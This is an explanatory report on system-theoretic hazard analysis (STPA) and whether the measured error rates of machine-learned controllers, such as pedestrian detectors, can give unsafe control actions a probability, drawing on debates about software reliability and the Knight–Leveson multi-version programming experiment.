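# Error rates of machine-learned controllers and the case against probabilities in system-theoretic hazard analysis

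## What do hazard analysts and machine-learning engineers each mean by an unsafe or wrong output?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could hurt people or destroy something they value, ideally before the system is built. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it, and engineers have since applied it in aerospace, defence, nuclear power and other industries (Qi, Dong and colleagues, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). The analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous if a controller gave or withheld them at the wrong moment, and then for reasons why the controller might do that. The resulting list of dangerous commands and their causes contains no probabilities. Leveson and her co-author John Thomas think it should contain none where software is concerned, because in their view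 software does not fail at random.

Machine-learning engineers test a model on examples whose right answers they already know and report the percentage of its outputs that are wrong. Once a learned model brakes a car or flies an aircraft, the engineer's description and the hazard analyst's both apply to the same software, and the engineer's percentage closely resembles the probability that the analyst left out. Whether the two are the same depends on what the percentage is a percentage of and on what each profession counts as a bad output.

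### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of hazard analysis split a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the estimates. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects accidents that this approach misses, including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced a false touchdown signal. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The lander was lost without any part breaking, because the parts interacted in a way that the designers had not provided for.

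STPA rests on a theory of accidents that treats safety as a problem of control rather than breakage. Its basic unit is a loop in which a *controller* sends commands, called *control actions*, to a *controlled process* and gets *feedback* about what the process is doing. The controller contains a *process model*, which is its current representation of the process, and a *control algorithm*, which uses that representation to choose an action. Leveson and Thomas call the contents of the process model "beliefs", without implying that the controller has a mind. A stored value that stands for "the aircraft is on the ground" is a belief in this sense.

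Their main worked example is the automatic braking of an airliner. A computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) has an Autobrake function, which applies the wheel brakes without the pilots' help when the aircraft lands or the pilots abandon a takeoff. The control action is the Brake command. The process model has to include whether the aircraft has landed and whether the pilots have abandoned the takeoff. Feedback keeps the model up to date, for example from switches that sense weight on the wheels and from the angle of the throttle lever.

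The analysis then takes four steps (some authors count five, because they list the writing of safety requirements separately):

1. Define the purpose. The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as injury or damage to the aircraft, and the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard. "Brake failure" is not, because it is a possible cause of one.
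2. Model the control structure, a diagram of all the loops showing who commands whom and what feedback comes back. It leaves open whether anyone will obey.
3. Identify the *unsafe control actions* (UCAs). A UCA is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment.
4. Identify the *loss scenarios*, which explain how a UCA could come about, or how a perfectly good command could fail to take effect.

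In the third step the analyst goes through the control actions one at a time and asks of each how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas allow four ways, which they say are provably complete. For Autobrake they come out like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Autobrake example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | No Brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the system |
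| The controller provides it | A Brake command during a normal takeoff |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A Brake command too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking that ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The second row also includes commands of the right type but with the wrong amount or direction, such as braking too weakly or on one side only.

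A written UCA has five parts. In the takeoff case, the source is the BSCU Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, and the context is "during a normal takeoff". The fifth part is a link to the hazard, here deceleration after the aircraft has passed V1, the speed beyond which the crew is committed to taking off.

The context is the most important part of a UCA, because nobody can say whether a Brake command is dangerous without knowing what the aircraft is doing. If the command were dangerous in every context, the engineers would leave it out of the design. Leveson and Thomas also insist that the context describe the true state of the world, not the controller's picture of it. "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a proper UCA, but "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not, because the false belief is a cause of the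 unsafe command and belongs in the fourth step. This rule determines where a neural network's errors go in the analysis.

A UCA need not end in an accident. If Autobrake brakes early in the takeoff run, the pilots may notice, switch it off and continue. If it brakes just after V1 with a strong tailwind, the aircraft may leave the runway. Leveson and Thomas decline to argue about which is more likely, and they do not let an analyst dismiss a UCA because a back-up braking system exists. The designers do not want Autobrake to brake during a normal takeoff, even if something else might prevent an accident, so the analyst rewrites the UCA as a constraint that forbids such braking.

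The loss scenarios then give possible causes. Autobrake might fail to brake on landing because the anti-skid function momentarily drops the measured wheel speed to zero, so the process model shows the aircraft as already stopped. It might also fail because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and spin too slowly for touchdown to be detected. Or it might send the right command, but a broken actuator doesn't carry it out.

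### Controllers that learn from data

All of this works for any controller, and the handbook applies it to pilots as well as computers. A *learned controller* is one whose decisions depend on a model fitted to data rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. There are three kinds worth distinguishing.

A *perception network* turns raw sensor input into part of the process model, and ordinary code does the rest. For example, the network labels an object "pedestrian", and a hand-written rule determines whether the car brakes.

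A *trained policy* chooses the action itself. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) studied a planned autopilot that would bring an uncrewed-style wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader, with a safety pilot on board and a separate filter ready to override dangerous commands. The policy is a mapping from states or observations to actions, which a learning algorithm refines by trial and error over thousands to millions of simulated interactions. Such a network may have no separate representation of the other aircraft that an engineer could inspect.

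A *language-model agent* chooses its actions by producing text, some of which other software carries out as commands. Analysts have only recently applied STPA to such systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The controllers in that system include the model, a validation layer and an on-call engineer. One danger the analysis identifies is that a report goes out by email while validation errors are unresolved.

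Researchers debate how much STPA has to change for learned controllers. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that combined the two and found that most modelled only the system in operation, although a learned model's failure may originate in data collection or training. They therefore add control loops for the development process. *RL-STPA* (2026), which covers trained policies, argues that the analyst must reinterpret the steps because they no longer map neatly onto engineered parts. Both proposals are about causes, so they mostly concern the fourth step. The form of a UCA stays the same because it does not specify how the controller reaches its decision.

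### What an error rate measures

The machine-learning engineer's basic quantity has a short definition. Let *f* be a model and let *D* be a probability distribution over inputs, that is, a specification of how likely each possible input is to turn up. The *error rate* of *f* under *D* is

$$\mathrm{err}_D(f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x)\ \text{is wrong}\,]$$

or in words, the probability that the model's output is wrong on an input drawn at random from *D*. Textbooks call the same thing the risk or the generalization error. MIT's *Classification Fundamentals* defines it as the probability that the model's answer differs from the true label when someone draws an input and its label together.

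The definition relies on two things that do not come from the model, the standard of wrongness and the distribution *D*. For a network that labels images, the standard is usually the label a person attached. For a trained policy, several actions may be acceptable in a given state, and someone has to decide which of the others count as errors. A model's error rate also depends on *D*, so a pedestrian detector can have one rate on daylight images and a very different one on night images.

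Nobody can compute the error rate directly because nobody knows *D* in full, as Meila (2022) points out in her lecture notes *Prediction Concepts*. Engineers instead estimate it by drawing *n* inputs from *D*, running the model on each, and dividing the number of wrong outputs, *k*, by *n*. The model must not have trained on these inputs, or the test would partly measure memorization. This is why the whole field depends on splitting the data into a training set and a test set, as Hardt (2025) describes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

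Twelve errors in 1,000 trials give an estimated error rate of 1.2%. Another 1,000 inputs from the same distribution would probably give a slightly different count, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.9%.

That interval assumes *independent sampling*, which means that each input is a fresh draw from *D* and, once the error rate is known, the model's result on one draw gives an engineer no further information about its result on the next. Engineers can easily break this assumption without noticing. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 3,000 frames in five minutes. If those frames show a handful of pedestrians on one street in one kind of light, they are near-copies of each other, and the engineer has tested only a handful of cases. Using the error rate to predict future performance also requires a second assumption, that future inputs will come from the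 same distribution. MIT lecture notes state this second assumption explicitly before defining risk.

The case that matters most in safety work is the one where the test turns up no errors. The estimate is then 0/*n*, which is zero, and nobody should believe it. A better question is how large the true error rate *p* could be without making the clean result surprising. One trial comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, all *n* of them come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Set that equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

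$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The *rule of three* gives 3/*n* as an upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate after *n* independent trials without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper gave the rule as valid for *n* above 30. At 30 trials the rule gives 10% and the exact calculation gives 9.5%, and the gap shrinks with more trials.

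Three thousand trials without an error support, at 95% confidence, a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%. A single error in the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. A claim of one in a million would take three million trials without an error. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a run of 3,000 trials without an error would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, a claim that would require some prior view of how good the model was likely to be.

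### A car that brakes for pedestrians

As an example, a car has a camera and a neural network that judges whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. The car brakes if the network judges that there is one. The unsafe control action (UCA) of interest is "the controller does not brake when a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path".

Engineers have built something very close to this, although only in simulation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency-braking system in which a radar detects objects ahead, a network uses the camera image to classify an object as a pedestrian or not, and a braking module then applies full braking power. The top-level requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can violate this by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking").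 The paper translates these failures into limits on the network's error rates, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and producing no more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres.

Borg and colleagues, who did not use STPA, rated the hazard of a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. An STPA analyst would not count on the driver braking and would keep the UCA, because in the worst case the driver is looking at something else.

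A network error and an unsafe control action (UCA) by the car can occur together, but either can happen without the other. If the network overlooks someone standing well back on the pavement, it has made an error, but the car has done nothing unsafe. If the radar in a SMIRK-like design fails to register a person in the road, the network never receives the image, so it makes no error, but the car still drives into the pedestrian. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes more generally that a UCA can occur even when every component in a loop is operating properly. In STPA, the network's mistake is a flaw in the process model, which is one of several loss scenarios for the same UCA.

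The two ideas also treat circumstances differently, since an error rate combines results from all of them. Course slides from Columbia call risk the standard "average-case" benchmark and warn that the simplest scoring method treats every mistake alike, so losing an important email to the spam folder counts the same as letting one advertisement through. Engineers can improve on this by weighting the mistakes or reporting misses separately, as Borg and colleagues did, but a miss rate is still an average over all the pedestrians in the test, near and far, walking and standing still. To identify a UCA, an analyst considers what the command would lead to in one particular context if everything else went badly. That outcome can be terrible even when the average is excellent. If few of the test images show a pedestrian in the road, a network that answers "clear" to every image will have a very low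 error rate, even though a car relying on it would never brake for a pedestrian.

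## Why do systems theorists decline to give unsafe control actions a probability?

Aviation engineers often write safety requirements as probabilities. Leveson and Thomas quote two such requirements for wheel brakes from an industry standard. Loss of all wheel braking during a landing or an abandoned takeoff must occur in fewer than 5 flights in 10 million, and undetected braking of a single wheel during takeoff must occur in fewer than 5 in a billion. Leveson and Thomas accept that these requirements might have been reasonable when brakes consisted almost entirely of hardware with known failure probabilities. But they say nobody can ensure that a design meets them now that aircraft brakes depend heavily on software.

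Leveson and Thomas make three kinds of claim against giving unsafe control actions a probability, but they don't separate them. The *conceptual* claim is that an unsafe command from software has no probability. The *epistemic* claim is that it has one, but nobody can work it out. The *methodological* claim is that even if somebody could work it out, engineers should not use it to decide which dangers to deal with. This report treats the claims as three versions of a *no-probability position*, though the labels are not Leveson and Thomas's.

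### Software does not fail at random

Traditional hazard analysis treats an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst can put a probability on such a chain only if the failures are *stochastic*, meaning that a probability distribution describes them well enough to study their average behaviour, even if nobody can predict a single case. They write that software and humans do not satisfy this assumption.

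In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson gave a reason for not assigning probabilities to unsafe control actions. Software is pure design, so it does not wear out. Brake discs of the same make wear through at different times, and an engineer with enough records can plot the distribution. But copies of a program all do the same thing if they start in the same state and get the same inputs, and they all share any design fault. A second computer running the same software would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander, because it too would have treated the signals from the unfolding legs as a touchdown.

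A trained pedestrian detector also gives the same answer to the same image every time once its parameters are fixed, so if it overlooks the person in one image, it will overlook her whenever it gets that image. (Some learned systems, including most language-model agents, choose their outputs partly at random.) The detector's error rate is still a probability, because it is defined as the chance of a wrong answer on an input drawn at random from the distribution *D*. The network itself doesn't have to be random. Leveson and Thomas's definition of "stochastic" doesn't specify where the randomness must come from, and software reliability theorists locate it in the inputs for ordinary programs too.

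It is also unclear how strictly Leveson means the conceptual version. In the 2019 paper she describes design features that reduce the likelihood of an unsafe control action (UCA), and they could not do that if a UCA had no likelihood. She may only mean that software lacks the kind of randomness that lets engineers apply the failure rate of one batch of brake discs to the next.

The strict claim would gain support if samples taken under the same stated conditions kept giving very different rates of wrong decisions by a learned controller, or if every choice of *D* gave a different rate and nobody had a reason to prefer one choice to another. A stable frequency of unsafe commands in actual use would be evidence against it. A stable rate on a test set is much weaker evidence, because the engineers introduced the randomness themselves when they drew the test images.

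### Nobody can predict the likelihood

Leveson wrote in 2019 about the *risk matrix*, a grid that engineers use to rate dangers by severity and likelihood. In the version she reproduces from an American military standard, a catastrophic but improbable event counts as a medium risk. She sees some problems with severity, but the biggest ones come from likelihood, which she calls "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Past frequencies describe past systems, and people usually build a new system because the old ones are no longer good enough. Even if the design stays the same, its use and surroundings change, and systems tend to drift towards higher risk.

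Leveson and Thomas describe a catalyst that engineers determined was inert in the 1970s. The engineers put its chance of contributing to an accident at zero. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and it played a part in two explosions at a company's chemical plants. The designers of a new plant for the same company still assumed that the catalyst was inert, and that plant had a serious accident too.

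Leveson's evidence comes mostly from comparing official risk assessments with STPA analyses of the same systems. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and considered only redundant hardware and rigorous software development as protections. The STPA team found realistic scenarios for all the failures that the official assessors had dismissed as improbable. In another case, a naval vessel went into service based on its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson writes that the accident sounds like one of the scenarios in the STPA analysis, which the officials had ignored.

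She calls this evidence anecdotal, and it is. A realistic scenario can still be rare, so finding it does not prove the official rating wrong. Leveson, in the slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), adds that every accident she has seen had a probabilistic assessment showing that it could not happen. But her sample includes only accidents, so it leaves out every assessment that correctly rated an accident improbable. The same slides mention two scientific evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment, from the 1980s and 2002, in which the results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. That variation is more worrying because it does not depend on selecting accidents.

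Leveson and Thomas also give the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Even a thousand aircraft flying day and night would log only 336,000 hours in that time. If the manufacturer's figure had been right for such malfunctions, the chance of two or more in those two weeks would have been less than one in a thousand, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A battery is hardware, however, so this example is a reason to distrust predictions in general, not only predictions about software.

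Much of Leveson's argument is about guesswork. She draws on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people judge risks. People who can't easily think of a way for something to happen, for instance, may conclude that it won't. She also complains that assessors either leave out software and human behaviour or make up probabilities for them. These objections don't apply to an error rate, which engineers get by counting. But her argument about change still applies, because engineers count errors on one set of inputs and then want to use the result for another set, later and somewhere else.

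Leveson still proposes rating likelihood, but by the strength of the controls against each cause of a hazard. From best to worst, her ratings are for causes that designers can eliminate, causes they can make rarer, causes that the system or its operators can detect and mitigate, and causes that only training and procedures can address. She acknowledges that this assumes the controls affect the likelihood of an unsafe control action, and suggests that engineers could also estimate how well they have handled each cause within its category. A pedestrian detector's miss rate looks like that sort of estimate, although she doesn't suggest using one.

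To refute the epistemic version, someone would have to predict, before a learned controller is released, how often it will give an unsafe command, and then find that the deployment record agrees. One success could be luck, so several would be better, including some after the software or the roads had changed. If we take "with any accuracy" literally, even a prediction within a factor of ten would be enough. A regulator who insists on fewer than 5 failures in a billion flights would want far more than that. By the rule of three, direct evidence for that figure would take about 600 million independent flights without a failure. The epistemic version gains support if rates in deployment keep differing from test results by amounts nobody foresaw, or if nobody can find out how often the dangerous contexts occur.

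### A rare danger is still a danger

Even if somebody knew the rate, Leveson and Thomas would not let an analyst cross out an unsafe control action for being rare, because STPA is a worst-case method. This version of the objection isn't specific to software and would apply equally to a brake disc whose exact failure rate everyone knew.

Systems theorists decline for practical reasons. In their view, a very common cause of accidents is that engineers identified a danger but ignored it because they had calculated that it was unlikely enough. They advise against using probabilities, formal or informal, to justify ignoring a hazard or one of its causes.

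They also worry that analysts who set out to produce probabilities exclude the scenarios they cannot quantify. Leveson, who makes this argument, helped certify TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, in the early 1990s. The analysts on that project built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can lead to a hazard, and did not restrict it to events they could quantify. She considers it the most complete fault tree she has seen in 35 years.

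Engineers also can't measure a network's error rate until they have collected data and trained the network. By then, they should already have decided what the car must never do. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 claim that engineers make 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions while a system is still a concept.

Engineers who are told to design a UCA out may not be able to if the controller is learned. A pedestrian detector typically produces a score, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold. If the engineers lower the threshold, the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for shadows, and braking hard for a shadow on a motorway is also a UCA. A worst-case analysis lists both mistakes, but to choose a threshold the engineers also need some idea of how often each one happens and how much harm it does.

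Leveson and Thomas would probably tell the engineers to change the design instead, for example by adding a second sensor or making the car drive more slowly. This is often good advice, but the new design is likely to have thresholds too. They also accept that some compromises are unavoidable. The TCAS specification, for example, lists limitations that its designers could not eliminate and accepted as risks. They mainly object to using a low rate to drop a UCA from the list. That objection does not cover using rates to choose between two designs when neither eliminates the UCA.

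The methodological version of the argument would gain support from cases in which a team neglected an unsafe control action because its network had a low error rate, and the action then led to a loss. It would be weakened if teams that used error rates to choose between designs built safer systems than teams that worked only from a list of unsafe control actions.

### Good components can make a dangerous system

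Even with accurate figures for every component, an engineer may not be able to calculate how safe the whole system is. Leveson and Thomas write that such calculations work only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the system and are free of feedback loops, and if analysts can study their interactions in pairs.

Systems theorists illustrate the problem with an aircraft signal that means "flaps extended". It could mean that the flaps have left the "up" position, which is true almost as soon as they start to move, or that they have reached their first extended setting, which may take another 5 to 10 seconds. It could also report the position of the pilot's lever, which will be misleading if the hydraulics have failed and the flaps haven't moved. If the flap engineers change the signal's meaning, the document that describes the connection may stay the same, and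 the designers of the systems that rely on the signal may never hear about the change.

Independence matters just as much for a learned controller with a back-up. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the driver also misses 1%. If the misses are independent, both miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. But if the detector misses the same people as the driver, such as those in dark clothes at night, both miss 1 in 100.

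A separate problem is that an ordinary test set leaves out feedback, since its images stay the same whatever the network outputs. A driver who has come to trust the detector may stop watching the road. In the formation-flying autopilot that Hobbs and colleagues studied, every command moves the aircraft and so changes the network's next input.

The combined failure still has a probability, which in the bad case is 1 in 100. The engineer can't get that number by multiplying the two component figures, and would have to measure how often the detector and the driver fail together. So the argument about independence supports the epistemic version, at least against calculations from components, but not the conceptual one.

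A separate argument is that reliable components can still be unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software wasn't supposed to run while the legs unfolded, which may be why its requirements didn't mention the false signals the unfolding produced. The software engineers started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software did what its requirements specified, so a test against them could have found an error rate of zero.

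In a similar case, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile during a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the software instead fired a live missile from a better position. The software was working as designed, but apparently nobody involved knew it could do this.

A learned model's error rate has the same limitation. A detector can match every label in its test set while the rule that acts on its output brakes too late. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI systems, argues for analyzing the whole system, not just the model, its developers and its users separately.

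Leveson compares assessors who concentrate on component failures, because they have data on them, to a drunk who looks for his lost wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there. Engineers could be tempted to rely on error rates in the same way, since these are much easier to obtain than the probability of an unsafe command.

### One version can fail without the others

If the conceptual version is true, it largely settles the argument, because nobody can estimate or use a probability that doesn't exist. Even if it is false, the other versions may still be true. There may be a definite probability that a car will fail to detect a pedestrian next winter, even though nobody has the data to estimate it. Or engineers may know that the car fails to detect one pedestrian in ten million and still be right to add another sensor.

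The methodological version could also be wrong even if the epistemic one is right. Engineers who can't estimate the rates still have to decide which unsafe control action to work on first, and a rough ranking by likelihood may be better than none. Leveson's scale of control strengths is itself a rough ranking of this kind.

Showing that a detector has a stable error rate on test images therefore weakens, at most, the conceptual version of the argument against probabilities. An engineer can't tell from that rate how the detector will perform on next year's roads, or whether to drop the unsafe control action from the analysis.

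### What Leveson and Thomas have written about machine learning

Systems theorists have written very little directly about learned controllers. In her 2024 slides, Leveson mentions machine learning once, in a list of new research, as an example of a technology that researchers are extending STPA to cover. She also states that probabilistic risk assessment doesn't work for software, new technology or new designs. A learned controller could be all three, but Leveson does not discuss error rates.

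*Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024) examines a language model as a hazard analyst, not as a controller. Thomas gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook, asked it to analyse a generic satellite, reviewed the results and asked for corrections where needed. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes lessons from auditing government STPA projects. Its title slide quotes the mathematician John von Neumann as saying that there is no point in being exact if you don't know what you are talking about.

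Leveson and Thomas object to many risk figures, but no known text by either of them discusses the error rates of learned models. Anyone who applies their objection to those rates is therefore extending an argument they made about software in general.

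## Does a program that always repeats its mistakes have a failure rate?

Safety engineers call a failure *systematic* if it comes from a design fault and recurs whenever the same conditions do. They call it *random* if it comes from wear or a chance defect, as most hardware failures do. The conceptual version of the no-probability position holds that only random failures have probabilities and that all software failures are systematic, so an unsafe command from software has no probability. Bev Littlewood, who studies software reliability at City University London, has argued against this reasoning since the 1980s.

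### The fault is repeatable, but its trigger is unpredictable

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the distinction very misleading, because "systematic" describes how a fault shows itself, not when failures happen. A program that has failed on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. But people who depend on the program want to know when it will next fail, and nobody knows in advance when a triggering input will next arrive. Littlewood concludes that engineers need probabilities for systematic failures too, and that the measures they use for hardware also suit software. The measure might be a failure rate per hour for a system that runs continuously, and it is the *probability of failure on demand* for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor shutdown system.

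The same reasoning applies to coins. A machine that tossed a coin exactly the same way every time would keep getting the same side, and people give heads a probability of one half because real tosses vary. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, imagines a company that sells coins for tossing and has tested them indoors, in summer, in still air. A customer wants to use one in a windy beer garden in winter. The company can promise only the same results in the same circumstances. Ladkin adds that nobody nowadays thinks a probability is inherent in a situation. That is a little too strong, since his own list of current views includes one that treats chances as real tendencies, but Littlewood's argument works on either view.

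A program therefore has no failure rate by itself. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Tockey (2015) gives the example of a program that reads a whole number and adds one. It works unless the input is the largest number the computer can store. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers picked at random, the program fails about once in 4.3 billion runs, but it fails every time for a user who always enters the largest number.

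Some engineers accept all this and still object to the word "reliability". In the same discussion, Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, agreed that the environment was almost certainly random, but held that the software was not and therefore had no reliability. A reply suggested speaking of the reliability of the software and its environment as a pair, which left little more than the word in dispute. A hazard analyst needs the rate for the pair because she wants to know about a car on real roads.

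Whether that rate is steady enough to be useful is a factual question. Ladkin recalls that computer operators in the 1970s and 1980s knew roughly what proportion of restarts would hang, perhaps one in six or one in ten. If the proportion changed, they suspected the hardware. This is an anecdote, but it describes a stable frequency of software failure in use, which the strict conceptual claim rules out. Littlewood reports that some industrial teams have predicted reliability from tests and later confirmed the predictions in operation, though he gives no figures.

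### A counter and a leap day

Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, two British safety consultants, make the most detailed case against Littlewood in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). They attack a model used in many reliability calculations, the *Bernoulli process*, which is a series of trials that, like coin tosses, each end in one of two outcomes, here success or failure. The probability of success is the same in every trial, and no trial influences the next. Daniels and Tudor accept that a program either gives the right output or doesn't, but they deny that its chance of success usually stays the same from run to run.

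In one of their examples, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so on run 65,536 it goes back to zero and the program gives a wrong output. An engineer who had watched the 65,535 correct runs before that would be very confident in the program. In another example, a program can't handle 29 February. Engineers who started it on 1 March 2016 would have recorded 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it would have failed the next day.

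Suppose the counter program works normally after each wrong output, so that it fails once in every 65,536 runs. After 65,535 clean runs, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 21,800. The leap-day program has one bad day every four years, or about once in 35,000 hours, and its clean record supports a bound of one failure in 11,680 hours. Both bounds are correct for the long-run average but badly wrong for the next run or the next day, because these failures come on a schedule and the rule assumes that they don't.

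A fault that doesn't go away is worse. Daniels and Tudor point out that a program may halt the processor, after which every run fails until somebody resets it. The long-run failure rate then depends mostly on how quickly somebody notices, which can't be estimated from a record with no failures.

Ladkin replies that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. A trial needs a known starting state, an input that triggers the program and an outcome. If engineers clear the memory before every run, the counter starts at zero each time and the fault never appears. If they don't, each run depends on the runs before it, so the series is not a Bernoulli process and shouldn't be modelled as one. An engineer who doesn't know the current count could still give the next run a 1 in 65,536 chance of failing.

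Daniels and Tudor don't think running a million copies for an hour each is as good as running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin thinks the two are the same in the respects that matter, at least if each run is a proper trial. The counter shows why that condition is needed, since one copy that runs a million times would fail 15 times, but a million fresh copies that run once each would never reach the limit.

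Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini also replied, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022). They call the leap-day case a textbook mistake, because the engineers should have sampled all the dates on which the program would run. Ladkin similarly argues that the date is an input, so every future date lies outside the record, and he doubts that anyone could have justified much confidence about those dates.

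Daniels and Tudor had partly anticipated this reply. They write that it is very difficult to identify everything in the environment that a program depends on, and one of Ladkin's own stories supports them. Experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea to see how a ship would cope, and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use those signals, but a small component from a supplier relied on them for timing. Nobody could have sampled that input properly without knowing it existed. Testers who know that a program depends on the date can at least set the clock forward to 29 February, but they can't take pictures now of the pedestrians who will be on the road next winter.

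The counter program's runs are not independent, and the leap-day program's test dates are not representative of the dates that follow. These are reasons to distrust a particular estimate, but they don't refute the idea of a failure rate, so they support the epistemic version of the no-probability position. Tockey noticed a similar confusion on the mailing list, where some people argued that deterministic software makes reliability irrelevant, while others only doubted that anyone could show that test inputs were a fair sample of real ones.

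Daniels and Tudor have one example that is harder to answer this way. An attacker can hide a feature in a program and decide what will trigger it, and the program may work normally for years. Ladkin says that ordinary models already cover hidden features if their triggers occur at random, but concedes that modelling becomes difficult if they don't. An attacker picks the moment because it will do harm, so past inputs may be a very poor guide to what she will do. The same goes for someone who designs a jacket to fool a pedestrian detector. One could still state a probability of attack as a degree of belief, but it would not be a measured rate.

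The simple model works well for some systems. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Demands on it may come a year apart, so the result of one is unlikely to affect the next, and engineers have good reasons to expect the probability of failure to stay roughly constant for some time. Daniels and Tudor themselves make an exception for a safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs.

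Controllers in STPA usually keep a memory, because the process model stores what earlier feedback showed. Engineers can often handle this by choosing a longer trial, as Ladkin (2015) describes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. If a program returns to a fixed starting state from time to time, everything it receives between two resets can count as one input. For a car that tracks pedestrians from frame to frame, a whole encounter with a pedestrian would be a more sensible trial than a single camera image. But if one trial of an operating system runs from start-up to shutdown, its input is a very long sequence that will probably never occur again, and Ladkin cannot see how anyone could show that future sequences would follow the same distribution.

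### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nancy Leveson helped measure the failure rates of deterministic programs long before the *STPA Handbook*. In 1986, she and John Knight of the University of Virginia published an experiment on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. Advocates of the technique assumed that the versions would fail independently, so two would very rarely be wrong together.

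In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at two American universities and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the correct outputs for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program so that a common set of tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Twenty-seven programs passed. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on the same million random test cases and compared their outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

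The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times in the million, just under 1%. To see whether they failed independently, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate as its probability of failure *pᵢ* on a random test. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given test is

$$P_0 = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{27})$$

and the probability that exactly one fails is

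$$P_1 = P_0\left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \cdots + \frac{p_{27}}{1-p_{27}}\right)$$

The probability that two or more programs fail together is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. At the observed failure rates, this is about 127 tests in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

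Some students made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not find that experience prevented shared mistakes. The program by the student with the most experience of real-time software shared several faults with other programs.

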